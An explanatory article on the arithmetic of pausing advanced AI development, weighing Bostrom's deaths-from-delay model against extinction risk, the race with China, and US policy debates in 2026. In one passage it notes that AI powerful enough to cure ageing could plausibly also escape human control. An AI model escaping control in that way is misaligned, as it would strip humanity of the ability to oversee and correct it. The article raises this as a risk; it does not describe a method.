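Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8 percent of the world's population. With a risk of 10 percent and a delay of half a year, the pause saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it cuts the risk by more than 0.36 percentage points (0.9 × 0.008 × 0.5 = 0.0036), to below 9.64 percent. In a population of 8 billion, a cut of exactly 0.36 points saves about 29 million people on average, the same number who would die because of the delay.

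| Length of delay | Cut in risk needed if the risk is 10% | Cut in risk needed if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.08 points | 0.05 points |
| Half a year | 0.36 points | 0.2 points |
| Ten years | 7.5 points | 4.2 points |

The ten-year figures account for the decline in annual deaths as fewer people remain. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can easily justify a short pause, but a ten-year pause would have to remove three-quarters of the danger. For someone who puts the risk at 50 percent, a ten-year pause would only have to reduce it to just under 46 percent. This helps explain why the people most afraid of AI want the longest delays, even though their assumptions also imply that delay leads to deaths.

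How quickly the danger falls matters as much as how large it is. At a risk of 10 percent, another year of waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is falling by more than about 0.7 percentage points a year. If safety research removed 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting would never be worth it. The best delay would be a little under five years if it removed 20 percent, and a year and a half if it removed 90 percent. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a fuller model, where very slow and very fast safety progress both favour going ahead early. In most of his cases the best delay is under ten years, but it is longer when the initial danger is very high and progress is slow. Giving less weight to distant years, as economists often do, also makes the best delay longer, because centuries of extra life then count for less.

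For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before using it fully. Amodei's waiting period is similar, since the company finishes a model and then holds it back. That plan also fits Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early for researchers to learn much from it.

### What the calculation leaves out

In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact figures and explains that he set aside the question of what would best reduce existential risk.

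That omission matters a great deal because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. If another 100 billion people will be born as long as humanity survives, and a delay does not prevent their births, counting them equally with people alive today lowers the threshold for a half-year delay from 0.36 points to less than 0.03. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on this view if they made extinction less likely. Governments rarely give people in distant centuries that much weight, but they don't ignore them completely, and most parents care what happens after they die.

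The calculation also probably overstates how many deaths a delay would cause. It assumes that a success would end nearly all deaths at once, but cures would take time to develop, test and distribute, so some of the people who died during a pause would have died anyway. Medical researchers could also keep using existing models during a pause on more capable ones.

The averages don't show how the interests of young and old people conflict. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, so a six-month delay is worthwhile for them if it cuts AI risk by about 0.03 percentage points. For someone with a 5 percent chance of dying each year, the cut would have to be more than 2 points. But not everyone judges delay by their own odds. Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, called the case for acceleration abhorrent.

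A more practical objection is that a pause might not lower the risk. If only American companies stopped, China could overtake them, since its best open-weight models were about three months behind in December. Amodei said the lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-month American pause could erase that lead and put a less careful developer in front. Lifland sees the short lead as a reason to seek an agreement with China, because he thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the lead. Amodei said he would accept a pause that was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but thought it unlikely, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

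Companies could also keep improving their methods and buying chips during a pause in training. Their first models afterwards might then be a sudden leap, leaving less time for anyone to adapt. The post on filing hashes with an auditor gives this as a reason to restrict the use of finished models rather than training.

A third worry is that a short pause might turn into a long one. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring years of stagnation. If a planned half-year pause lasted ten years, the reduction in risk needed to justify it would rise from 0.36 to 7.5 points. There is little evidence either way. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning it announced its delay, which suggests investors can tolerate a modest one, but they knew the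 company's research was continuing.

A short pause would nevertheless need to reduce the risk only slightly to be worthwhile. Cutting a 10 percent risk by 0.36 percentage points means removing about one twenty-eighth of it. Six months in which companies fixed known security holes and tested their models properly might plausibly do that, provided rivals did not use the time to take the lead. Whether a ten-year pause is worthwhile depends much more on the agreement with China than on this calculation.

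### The costs that politicians cite

Politicians seldom discuss the people who might die waiting for a cure if AI is delayed. The objections to a pause that Newsweek reports are that it would stunt innovation and make America less competitive against China. Trump and Johnson also cited competition with China in September. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that members of both parties at a congressional hearing in June 2026 wanted to keep America's lead. Bostrom's paper does discuss the people waiting for cures, as does, less directly, the essay by Amodei, who started out as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family.

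One reason may be that the humanitarian argument is awkward for opponents of regulation. Delay would lead to millions of deaths only if AI is about to become powerful enough to defeat ageing, and AI that powerful could plausibly also escape human control. An official who dismisses that danger as science fiction can't easily treat the cures as certain. Officials can more easily argue that delay would lose a lead over China, because that argument requires only that AI matters to the economy and the armed forces.

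Supporters of a pause don't estimate its cost either. In his December speech, Sanders accepted that the fears might prove misplaced and said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That is a reason to accept some cost, but it doesn't indicate how much. He spoke about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being as well as extinction, so his extinction warning did not replace present concerns.

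More fundamentally, Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek she was uncertain whether the federal government had any legal mechanism for an industry-wide pause. She expected more targeted restraints through product liability and export controls. A new law could create that power, if it survived a veto.

Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, has described the all-or-nothing debate that critics of existential-risk talk object to. He complained that Washington too often treats the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether, which he called "a false choice". He responded by founding a House group to work on AI safety with Don Beyer, another Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In his case, the problem led to more work on moderate rules, and he did not name a bill that had failed because of it.

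No official body appears to have published an estimate of what a pause would cost. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a full committee has approved it, and the Sanders bill has not reached that stage. Even then, the office would mainly estimate the effect on the federal budget, leaving out the lives that earlier cures might save and the value of a lead over China. The British government's study of losing access to American models is closer, but it concerns a foreign government cutting Britain off. Congress may therefore hold its first votes on a pause in 2027 without an official figure for the cost of delay or for the risk that a pause is meant to reduce.
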